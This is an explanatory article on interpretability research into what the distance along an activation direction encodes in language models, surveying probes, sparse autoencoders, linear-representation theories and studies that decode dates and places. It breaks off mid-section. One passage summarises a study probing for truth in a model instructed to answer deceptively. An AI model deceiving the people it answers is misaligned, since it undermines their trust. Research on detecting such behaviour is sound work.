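# What the distance along an activation direction encodes in language models: presence, confidence, intensity or quantity

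## Activations, directions and four readings of a projection

Large language models compute with long lists of numbers, and much of the research into their inner workings assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. For example, when a text is in French, the model's internal state lies some distance along a direction for French. This distance varies from text to text, and the assumption alone doesn't determine what it means. The distance could mark only that the concept applies, or it could also track the model's confidence that the concept applies, how strongly it applies, or a value on a scale such as temperature or calendar year.

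Anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour from its internals has to determine what distance along an activation direction encodes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) says that a full explanation must do more than show that an internal feature switches on exactly when a concept is present. It must also account for how strongly the feature switches on, or argue that the strength means nothing.

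### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, thousands of them in current models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, instead of replacing it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). After the last layer, the model converts the running vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

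An activation, called a "representation" in many papers, is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. A direction is a vector of length one that researchers take to stand for a concept or property.

One activation can carry many concepts at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as a sum,

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the direction for one feature of the input and each x is the amount of that feature. The meaning of the x's is what is in dispute. There is a complication even at this stage. Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis is that networks store more features than their vectors have entries, so the directions cannot all stand at right angles to one another, and a strongly active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. A small amount along a direction may therefore be leakage from some other concept.

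### How researchers find a direction

The simplest method is to subtract one average activation from another. To get a "hot weather" direction, a researcher collects sentences about hot weather and sentences about other weather, averages the activations in each group, subtracts the second average from the first (v = μ₊ − μ₋), and scales the result to length one. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses this method but sorts the examples by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, to capture what the model treats as valid or plausible.

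Researchers can find a direction by training a linear probe. They freeze the language model, record its activations, and fit a separate linear model that predicts a label or a number from them. The fitted weights, one per entry of the activation, give the direction that best predicts that label or number.

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, each with a non-negative coefficient. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a version in which an encoder computes a score for every learned direction and sets all but the k largest to zero. A decoder then multiplies the remaining scores by their directions and adds up the results. Training brings this sum closer to the original activation. After training,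 a person or (often) another language model looks at the texts that produce high coefficients for a direction and names it. Some ways of training SAEs make the coefficients systematically too small, a distortion known as shrinkage.

### Projection, norm and cosine

The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a study of simulated agents, defines it as the signed component of the activation along a concept vector of length one. The sign is negative when the activation points away from the concept.

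If an activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the projection is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The activation's norm, or length, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine is the projection divided by the norm, 3/5 = 0.6, and depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction. Doubling the activation to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 6 and the norm to 10 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. The activation (3, 0) has the same projection as (3, 4), but its cosine is 1 because it points exactly along the direction.

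Researchers score concepts by both projection and cosine, and the two measures can disagree. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) scores sentences by projection, while *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) ranks adjectives by cosine. If a model stored intensity by lengthening the whole activation vector, the cosine would not change. It is also not obvious which measure is closer to what the model responds to, because normalization layers rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it.

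### Four readings of one number

Suppose a researcher has a "hot weather" direction and gives the model four descriptions of a day: "mild", "perhaps hot", "scorching" and "31 degrees". The four readings of a projection predict different values for these descriptions.

| Reading | "mild" | "perhaps hot" | "scorching" | "31 degrees" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | low cluster | one cluster or the other | high cluster | high cluster |
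| Confidence | low | in between | high | high, if the scale is clearly Celsius |
| Intensity | low | about where "hot" falls | highest | below "scorching" |
| Value | at a mild day's temperature | at a hot day's temperature | at an extreme day's temperature | at 31 |

On the presence reading, the projection encodes only whether a feature is present, so projections from many texts should form two clusters, with only noise inside each. One way to test this is to discard the sizes and measure what is lost. Quirke and colleagues forced every SAE coefficient to be 0 or 1 and found that the rebuilt activations became less accurate and the model's next-token predictions worse, so the sizes had carried some information. The 0-or-1 features scored as easier to interpret on average, but the advantage disappeared once the scores accounted for how often each feature fires. *Weight-sparse transformers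 have interpretable circuits* tried a similar replacement on small models of Python code, allowing two values per feature. It often worked, but there were exceptions. One feature took three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Others grew steadily as the text went on. The presence reading may be right for some features and wrong for others in the same model.

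On the confidence reading, the projection tracks the probability the model assigns to the concept. "Perhaps hot" would then fall in the middle, and so might "31 degrees" with no unit, which is hot in Celsius but just below freezing in Fahrenheit. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers some evidence that activations carry such information. In two of the three models studied, projections onto a confidence direction correlated with the model's commitment to a proposed answer (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64, where 1 means identical order). In the third, the correlation was zero. But that direction was built to capture confidence itself, so the result doesn't show that doubt about another concept, such as heat, also affects the projection onto that concept's direction.

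The intensity reading is older. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (2020) ranked adjectives from scales such as warm, hot, scalding along a direction in the activations of BERT, an early language model. *Circuits Updates* (2024), by interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic, later generalized the idea as "intensity as scaling", in which lengthening a feature's vector increases its strength without changing its meaning. This reading requires only that distance along the direction increase with degree. "Scorching" must lie beyond "hot", and "hot" beyond "mild", but the gaps can be any size.

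The value reading is stricter because it treats the projection as a coordinate, so descriptions of 21, 26, 31 and 36 degrees should fall in order and at equal intervals. The usual check is to train a linear probe to predict the numbers and compute R², the share of variation in the true values that its predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative R² means the probe does worse than always guessing the average. Predictions can follow the right order even when their values are wrong. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on strings of nested brackets and probed them for depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. On strings unlike those in training, the predictions still rose and fell with the true depth, but R² was negative, so the correlation alone would have wrongly suggested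 a depth coordinate.

The four weather phrases do not separate the confidence, intensity and value readings well. A scorching day is both hotter than a mild one and more certainly hot, so all three readings predict that it projects far along the direction. Telling them apart requires phrases where the more certain one describes the lower temperature, such as "possibly scorching" and "definitely hot, but only just". If the projection encodes confidence, "definitely hot, but only just" should be further along, and if it encodes intensity, "possibly scorching" should be. If it encodes presence, the two should not differ, provided both count as hot.

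### What yes/no labels leave open

Most directions come from examples with only two labels, such as hot and not hot. Training rewards the probe for putting the two groups on opposite sides of a threshold, and a probe can do this under any of the four patterns. For example, with the threshold at 0.5, projections of 0, 0, 1, 1 give the same accuracy as projections of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9.

The two groups of training sentences usually differ in more than the labelled property. Suppose the sentences about hot weather are also, on average, more certain in tone and report higher temperatures than the rest, and the model represents topic, certainty and temperature along separate directions u₁, u₂ and u₃. The difference of means is then a·u₁ + b·u₂ + c·u₃, where a, b and c are the average gaps between the two groups along these directions. If the three directions are at right angles, a projection onto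 this mixture rises with each property, and the labels provide no way to separate their contributions.

Logistic regression, a common type of probe, converts the projection into a number between 0 and 1. This number is the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is "yes", though it is easily mistaken for the language model's confidence. When the two groups separate perfectly, the probe's weights keep growing throughout training unless the researcher penalises large weights. Whether a sentence gets 0.8 or 0.99 therefore depends partly on the probe's training settings.

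Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes on company-report sentences with yes/no labels for environmental, social and governance content. They then built ten-sentence paragraphs containing between zero and ten sentences on the topic. Scores closely tracked the number of on-topic sentences, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.93 for probes that averaged the activations over the paragraph. Averaging would produce much the same rise if the probe detected only whether each sentence was on topic, because a paragraph with six "yes" sentences averages out higher than one with three. The experiment therefore supports the score as a measure of how much of a text concerns a topic, but provides little evidence about how strongly any one sentence does. Hazenoot and colleagues leave the measurement of degree open until someone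 checks the scores against human-graded labels.

### Decoding is not use

Even with better labels, a successful probe would show only that the information can be decoded from the model's activations, not that the model uses it to make predictions. Belinkov (2021) describes this limitation in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, in which researchers train the language model first and then train the probe separately on stored activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that did or did not require a given grammatical property, and probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also reach high performance by memorising which words carry which label, without finding much in the model.

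Researchers have to change a model's activations and observe the output to find out what the model uses. Sharma and colleagues did this with their bracket models. Removing the direction for depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder tasks. Cutting the single attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for cutting a random link. The models may still use depth, because further interventions showed that the decodable directions help them work out where to attend. These results come from two-layer models on an artificial task.

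Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a full-size model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used an SAE to break a truth probe into features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False choice was to each. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Deleting 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 features ranked highly only by probe alignment and 1 percent for 16 random ones. In repeated runs with a slightly larger set, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 10.5 versus 5.9 percent, so the probe-only features seem to affect the answer, but only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects, where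 some middle-layer activations influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) gives the most direct result on magnitude. It asked a model to place bets after gains or losses that were either realised or still on paper, and a direction in the model's activations tracked whether these were realised. With controls for how the prompts differed, a projection one standard deviation higher went with a bet about 5 Swiss francs larger, which was not distinguishable from zero. Without those controls, the difference was 84 francs. Within matched pairs of prompts, the difference in projection had almost no correlation with the difference in bets (0.07) and none with the difference in risk-taking (0.001).

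## What theories of linear representation say about magnitude

In the betting experiment, the projection varied from prompt to prompt and the bets did not follow it. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts as directions. Researchers have formalized it in ways that imply different things about distance, so whether a result like this counts against it depends on the formalization. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The earliest, a 1976 cognitive science paper, used it for the hypothesis that people encode numbers along an imaginary number line, which is a claim about values. Most of the recent papers use it more loosely to mean that features are directions.

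*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For magnitude, the relevant difference is whether doubling an activation's distance along a direction preserves its meaning, strengthens it or changes it to a different one. Three examples illustrate the differences: a yes/no attribute (whether a word names an animal), a scale of adjectives (warm, hot, scalding) and a birth year (1902, for the philosopher Karl Popper).

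### A sum of features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues write an activation as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each x is a feature's value and each W is its direction. This puts few limits on magnitude, because each x can be any size. The features can depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the step from the x's to the activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to use this format partly because a neuron in the next layer can easily read a feature stored along a direction, using only its input weights.

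"Toy Models of Superposition" describes experiments on artificial features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, a choice the paper calls arbitrary. A small network compressed the features into a shorter vector and then tried to rebuild them. Training penalised squared error, which encouraged the network to preserve each feature's value as well as which features were present. But the values did not represent anything, such as a confidence or a temperature, so the experiments do not favour presence, confidence, intensity or quantity as the meaning of magnitude.

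The rebuilding step also treated small feature values differently from large ones. The network computed a score for each feature, added a bias, and set anything below zero to zero. With a negative bias, this removes the weak false signals that overlapping directions produce, but it can also remove weak true ones.

All three test cases fit the formula. "Animal" can have an x of 0 or 1, and the three adjectives can have x's of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 on a single "hot" direction. The model could encode Popper's birth year as a single x that grows with the year, or it could have a separate feature for each decade. A single x would be awkward because an x of 0 means that the feature is absent, so a sentence that mentions nobody's birth would be placed at the early end of the range of years.

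Even when the amounts are meaningful, projecting onto W may not recover them. Suppose a model writes two features along W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0.8, 0.6), each with an amount of 1. The activation is (1.8, 0.6), and its projection onto W₁ is 1.8. Reading the first feature with the vector (1, −4/3) gives the correct amount, 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, because this vector is perpendicular to W₂. The closer W₂ is to W₁, the longer this reading vector becomes and the further it turns away from W₁. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vectors for writing and reading one feature can be almost perpendicular, although they have to line up if both must have norms near 1. Training a probe estimates a reading vector, whereas a difference of means estimates a writing vector, so the two methods can assign different amounts to the same activation.

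### Intensity as scaling

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models*, revised its definition of linear representation in Anthropic's July 2024 notes. According to Olah, the original conflated the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim the important one and bases the new definition on it, with two rules. Under "composition as addition", the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors. Under "intensity as scaling", lengthening or shortening a feature's vector changes only the feature's strength.

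A feature with many possible values, such as the day of the week, can then occupy a curve or a surface, but the rules constrain its shape. All points on a straight line drawn outward from zero, which Olah calls a ray, must represent the same value at different intensities. As the intensity falls, the whole curve or surface shrinks toward zero, or toward another fixed point if the layer adds a constant bias. Changing the value moves the activation to a different ray, which changes its angle.

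If "hot" is a single feature, then warm, hot and scalding should lie on one ray at increasing distances. "Animal" may or may not come in degrees. The birth years 1902 and 1957 are different values, so they need different rays, and an activation further out on the 1902 ray still means 1902. It is less clear what distance along that ray would encode. It might track how central the fact is to the passage, or the model's confidence in it.

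*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each feature's contribution as a vector from the feature's own curve or surface, multiplied by a non-negative number that marks the feature's presence. Under further assumptions about the model, the main theorem relates distances between values along the curve to the cosine between their vectors, which does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

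Olah also considered a third rule, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. This follows from the first two rules for one-dimensional features that point in well-separated directions. It may not follow for features on a continuous curve, because neighbouring values have nearly parallel vectors. A detector aimed at the 1902 ray would respond almost as much to 1903, so a strong 1903 could produce a higher reading than a weak 1902. Olah was unsure how to state this rule exactly and whether it belongs in the definition.

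*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives three possible definitions of linear representation. The weakest requires only that a flat boundary separate positive examples from negative ones, so a "hot" direction would qualify even if "scalding" projected less far along it than "hot". A stricter definition requires that a linear function read the feature from the activations with a small error on every input. The third allows a nonlinear layer to reduce interference between features first, and requires the error to be small only on average.

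### The cone definition

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines how a vector represents a concept by using pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For gender, the pairs include king and queen, and man and woman. At its final layer, a language model has a vector λ for the context and a fixed output vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). A vector represents gender if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all other such differences are positive multiples of it. A vector's positive multiples form its cone, and *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) calls this condition "cone-linearity".

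The definition requires each step to be a positive multiple of the same direction, and that multiple can be any size. The step from man to woman could be ten times as long as the step from king to queen, and the definition would fail only if one of the steps pointed elsewhere, for example backwards. It therefore fixes a concept's direction but not its magnitude. Park and colleagues define directions for contexts in the same way, using pairs such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They also prove that moving a context along a concept's direction raises the probability of that concept. This relates distance to odds, though the scale factor differs between word pairs.

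Another reason to distrust lengths at the final layer is that they can change without changing the model's predictions. For example, doubling every output vector and halving every context vector leaves each product λ·γ the same. Park and colleagues point out that any invertible linear map on the output vectors also preserves the predictions, provided that a matching map on the context vectors compensates for it. Such a map can stretch some directions and squeeze others, changing the norms of the context vectors and the cosines between them. Park and colleagues therefore choose a rule for measuring lengths and angles, the "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently (say, language and gender) are perpendicular.

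### One constant for every animal

The cone definition does not cover attributes such as "animal", because there is no natural list of word pairs whose members differ only in whether they name an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the theory to such attributes. Park, Choe and colleagues also wanted to add and subtract concept vectors, which requires lengths, but the directions they had so far had "no notion of magnitude".

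One theory of linear representation begins with a strict condition on the vector for "animal". Adding any positive amount of the vector to a context must make an animal word more likely, without affecting concepts that vary independently of "animal" or choices inside the category, such as mammal versus bird.

The theorem follows from how the model computes probabilities. Write ℓ for the animal direction and g(y) for the output vector of word y, measured with the causal inner product. Adding αℓ to the context multiplies the odds of "cat" against "dog" by

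exp(α(ℓ·g(cat) − ℓ·g(dog))).

If "cat" had a projection of 3 and "dog" a projection of 2, then adding one unit of "animal" would multiply the probability of "cat" relative to "dog" by about 2.7. The condition rules this out, so the two projections must be equal. The same argument applies to any two words that do not name animals. The output vectors therefore have only two values along the direction, one for animals and one for everything else. Shifting all output vectors by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so Park and colleagues choose the origin so that the value for everything else is zero. The value for animals is then a positive constant, which they use as the length of the concept vector.

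For words, the theorem implies a strict presence reading, with only two possible values along a direction. But it assumes that a perfect linear representation exists, which Park and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce. They expect the values to form two tight clusters instead. The theorem also covers only the fixed output vectors of words, not activations. The activation for a text can lie any distance along the animal direction, and the further it lies, the more probable an animal word becomes. For contexts, then, the same theory implies something closer to a confidence reading.

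Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. They estimated each concept vector from some of the words in a category and projected the remaining words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the output vectors among the words. These averages don't rule out differences of degree, since typical members of a category could project somewhat further than marginal ones.

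Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained similar results from random data in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. According to Lee and colleagues, this line of criticism is aimed at the original paper's other main finding, that concept vectors from different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular. Almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The criticism matters less for the two clusters, because the shuffled vectors did not reproduce them.

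The theory implies that if "hot" and "scalding" both count as words for heat, they must have the same projection onto the heat direction. The condition forbids that direction from changing choices inside the category, such as turning "hot" into "scalding". Park and colleagues also prove that contrasts inside a category are perpendicular to the category's vector. The difference between "hot" and "scalding" would therefore be perpendicular to the heat direction, whereas it would lie along that direction if intensity were encoded as scaling.

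Birth years can't lie on a straight line at the output either. If each year were a single word and the output vectors for 1901, 1902 and 1903 were equally spaced along a line, the score λ·γ would rise or fall steadily along it, so 1902 could never be the model's single top choice. Park and colleagues prove more generally that if a model can produce every possible distribution over a set of mutually exclusive values, the vectors for those values form a simplex (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four), in which no three corners share a line. Years could still lie on a line in earlier layers. Both theories from Park and colleagues cover only the final layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

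### Order without spacing

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, adapted the cone definition to quantities such as birth years, populations and latitudes. Take three people born in 1957, 1924 and 1902, with activations x_h, x_i and x_j. The property has a linear representation if the differences between activations lie along one vector u, so that

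x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u.

It has a monotonic representation if, in addition, α_hj > α_ij for every such triple. For example, the person born in 1957 must be further from the person born in 1902 than the person born in 1924 is.

Heinzerling and Inui add the second condition because they think the cone condition leaves the order open. It does if differences may point either way along u. But if "later minus earlier" must always be a positive multiple of the same u, the order follows from the cone condition, because the step from 1902 to 1957 is the step from 1902 to 1924 plus another positive step from 1924 to 1957.

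Either way, the definition doesn't fix the spacing. Multiples of 9 for 1924 and 10 for 1957 would satisfy it, but on the value reading 1924 should be at 4, because it is 22 years into the 55-year range. The adjective scale can satisfy the definition too, so a monotonic representation is compatible with both the intensity reading and the value reading. The extra condition has no effect on a yes/no attribute, which doesn't have three different values to compare. Longitude can't satisfy it everywhere, because the scale wraps around at 180 degrees.

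Taken literally, the definition is also too strict for real activations. Two people differ in more than their birth years, so the difference between their activations will not lie exactly along a birth-year vector. Heinzerling and Inui avoid this problem by shifting one person's activation by different multiples of u and checking whether the years in the model's answers follow the same order, which they mostly do.

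### Length or angle

The table applies each account to the three cases.

| Account | "Animal" | Warm, hot, scalding | Birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of features | any amount | any amounts | one amount for the year, or separate features for years or decades |
| Intensity as scaling | one ray, degrees allowed | one ray, growing length | a different ray for each year |
| Cone definition | does not apply without word pairs | steps towards hotter point the same way, at any length | steps towards later years point the same way, at any length |
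| Constant projection | one value for all animal words | one value for all heat words, with degree at right angles | output words for years cannot share a line |
| Monotonic representation | no added condition | in order, any spacing | in order, any spacing |
| Value reading | two values at most | needs a numerical scale | in order, at equal steps for equal gaps |

The theories conflict most sharply over birth years. Suppose an activation encodes the birth year 1902, and a researcher scales up the part that carries it. If scaling changes intensity, the year stays at 1902 and applies more strongly, but if the projection is a coordinate measured from zero, the year changes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against always treating the size of a feature's activation as the amount of a property in the input, and notes that a change in angle can change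 the meaning.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) discusses the conflict for features that encode a cosine, as when a model stores the months in a circle and gives each month a cosine and a sine coordinate. Doubling a cosine of 0.5 gives 1, which belongs to another month, and doubling it again gives 2, which belongs to no month. Each coordinate therefore fits the value reading. But doubling the cosine and sine together lengthens the vector without changing its angle, which is what intensity as scaling requires, so the same representation can satisfy both accounts.

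A similar arrangement is possible for birth years if they lie on a straight line that does not pass through zero. One direction could encode that the text concerns someone's birth year, and a second could encode the year itself. The activation for Popper, born in 1902, might have the coordinates (10, 2), and that for someone born in 1957 might have (10, 4). A linear probe on the second coordinate gives the correct years. If the intensity of the second activation is halved, to (5, 2), the probe outputs 1902, although the ratio of the two coordinates is still 0.4, compared with 0.2 for Popper. A linear probe can therefore be highly accurate even if intensity scales both coordinates, as long as intensity hardly varies in the test data. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher would have to scale both coordinates together and see whether the model's answer changes.

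### Concepts without a direction

All these definitions assume that the model stores the concept in its activations in some regular way. Following Smith (2024), Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. Language models that store weekdays in a circle are a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but not to Olah's broader definition, which allows features with more than one dimension.

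A more basic objection is that a model can act on a concept without storing it anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because a deep search favoured it, without any single quantity in the program representing the reason. If a language model handles a concept in this way, there is no distance to interpret, although a probe may still find a direction that correlates with the behaviour.

One defence of the linear representation hypothesis is that the directions exist but stand for things people would not recognise, such as a counter in some internal procedure. Current methods can't easily distinguish this from a failure of the hypothesis. Another defence is that when a network has to choose between two options, the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them matters, even if the concept has more dimensions. This second argument is plausible for yes/no attributes, but it accounts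 only for a direction and a threshold, not for what the distance from the threshold means.

Lee and colleagues object that the weak hypothesis is hard to refute, because its defenders can always exclude a counterexample from the "some" features it covers. They propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a particular model, layer and set of texts. The researcher specifies a target for each text, a measure of error and a tolerance, and the hypothesis holds if a linear function of the activation matches the targets within that tolerance. That the model uses the representation is a separate claim. By choosing the targets and the error measure, the researcher decides in advance what the hypothesis implies about magnitude. If the targets are yes/no labels and the error is the share of mistakes, it matters only which side of the boundary each activation falls on. Distances along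 the direction also have to be right if the targets are birth years and the measure is squared error.

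## Reading dates, places and other numeric facts from activations

Dates and places allow a strict test of the value reading, because every city has a known latitude and most famous people have a known year of death. Researchers have trained linear probes to predict these numbers from the activations for names, usually successfully, in models with 160 million to 72 billion parameters. It is harder to show that the probes' success comes from a coordinate in the model.

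### Ridge regression

The usual probe for numbers is ridge regression. The researcher runs a list of names through the model and stacks the activations into a table A, with one row per name and one column per entry of the activation. Another table, Y, holds the true values, with one column for a year or two for latitude and longitude. The probe is a set of weights W that turns each row of A into a prediction, and ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

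‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Here ‖Y − AW‖² is the total squared error of the predictions, and λ‖W‖² is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with several thousand weights could fit accidents of the training names. The best weights have an exact formula, in which I is the identity matrix:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

To set λ, the researcher tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts names left out of the fit.

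The penalty affects magnitudes more than order. Suppose activations had a single entry, equal to −1, 0 and 1 for three people who died in 1850, 1900 and 1950. Measured from the average year, the targets are −50, 0 and 50, and the formula gives a weight of 100/(2 + λ). With λ = 0, the weight is 50 and the predictions are exact. With λ = 2, the weight is 25 and the predictions are 1875, 1900 and 1925. The order and even spacing are preserved, but the first and last predictions have moved halfway to the average, and R² has dropped to 0.75.

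When a linear probe predicts a single number such as a year, its weights form one vector w. Each prediction is the activation's projection onto the direction of w, multiplied by the norm of w, plus a constant. Fitting the probe to the labels sets this norm, which converts units of activation into years. A high R² therefore shows that the projections are spaced like the years, up to a scale factor and an offset, but not that the model itself has a unit corresponding to a year.

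### Six datasets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) founded this line of work with *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They collected six sets of names with known locations or dates and gave each name to the Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and the smaller Pythia models. They recorded the activation at the last token of the name in every layer, fitted ridge probes on some of the names and tested them on the rest. To check whether a straight direction was enough, they also trained nonlinear probes, small neural networks with 256 neurons. The table gives R² on the test names, using activations from 60 percent of the way through the layers.

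| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7b, linear | Llama-2-7b, nonlinear | Llama-2-70b, linear | Llama-2-70b, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
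| Songs, films and books (release date, 1950 to 2020) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines (2010 to 2020) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes gained at most 0.02 in R² and often did worse, so a linear probe recovers nearly everything that a small network can. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. It was lowest on the New York dataset, probably because most of the schools, churches and bridges in it are obscure. Even the best R², 0.911, still leaves a typical error of about 30 percent of the standard deviation of the coordinates.

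Asking the model for the location or date before giving the name made little difference, so the model seems to compute this information whenever it processes the name. However, putting ten random tokens before the name did lower the scores.

### A latitude probe made of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model has no representation of latitude at all, only a yes/no feature for each country, with the features stored along directions at right angles to one another. A probe could then add up the country directions, each multiplied by the country's average latitude:

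w = 46·u(France) + 36·u(Japan) − 25·u(Australia) + …

The activation for Lyon contains the France direction once and no other country direction, so its dot product with w is 46. Every other place in France also gets 46, and every place in Japan gets 36. Countries are small compared with the world, so this probe would have a high R². But the model would represent only membership, and the probe would have learned the geometry from the labels. Distance along w would look like a value but would be a sum of presences. The same construction works for dates if the model has a feature for each decade or century.

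To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed every place in one country from the training data, fitted the probe on the rest and then applied it to the missing country. A probe made only of country features has no weight for a country it was never trained on. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. Their measure was "proximity error", the share of names whose predicted position is closer to the true location than the prediction for the right name is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are the averages for Llama-2-70b:

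| Dataset | Group removed | Error with the group in training | Error with the group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The errors for dates barely changed. For world places the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance, and for New York it came close to chance. Maps of the predictions show that the probes put a country left out of their training data in roughly the right direction from the rest of the data, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the probes pick up a feature the model has learned, but memorise the conversion from the model's coordinates into degrees.

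A latitude probe might also be a sum of separate directions, one for the latitudes of cities and another for those of lakes. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole type of entity out of the probe's training data, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and did not change for historical figures. It rose much more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation for these works stayed high, so the probe still ordered them well and its error was mostly in the offset.

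They also reduced each activation to its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and fitted probes on only the largest few. As they added components, the rank correlation rose quickly and R² rose slowly. Order is therefore easy to find with a few components, but predicting actual degrees or dates takes many more.

None of these tests fully answers the objection, because the model could have features for membership in groups of many sizes. If France is missing from the probe's training data, a feature for western Europe or for places with French names can still lead the probe to put Lyon near Belgium and Switzerland. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of features that ignores country and decade boundaries could explain their results. This possibility especially weakens the evidence from the good results for dates, since a missing century nearly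 always has a neighbour on either side, and people who died in 1790 have much in common with people who died in 1810.

They conjecture, but did not test, that the model combines membership with position. It would use a "discretized hierarchical mesh", a set of reference points at several scales, and represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points at each scale. The amount along a reference point's direction would then encode how close the place is to that point. Latitude would exist only as a combination of many such amounts, which a probe or a later layer of the model could compute.

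### The right country, but a poor order within it

If the model has a fine-grained coordinate, a probe should also order places correctly within a country. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on the world places and historical figures from the 2023 study. He compared both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B with static word vectors, which summarise the words that each word tends to occur near. For the static vectors, he represented each name as the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name.

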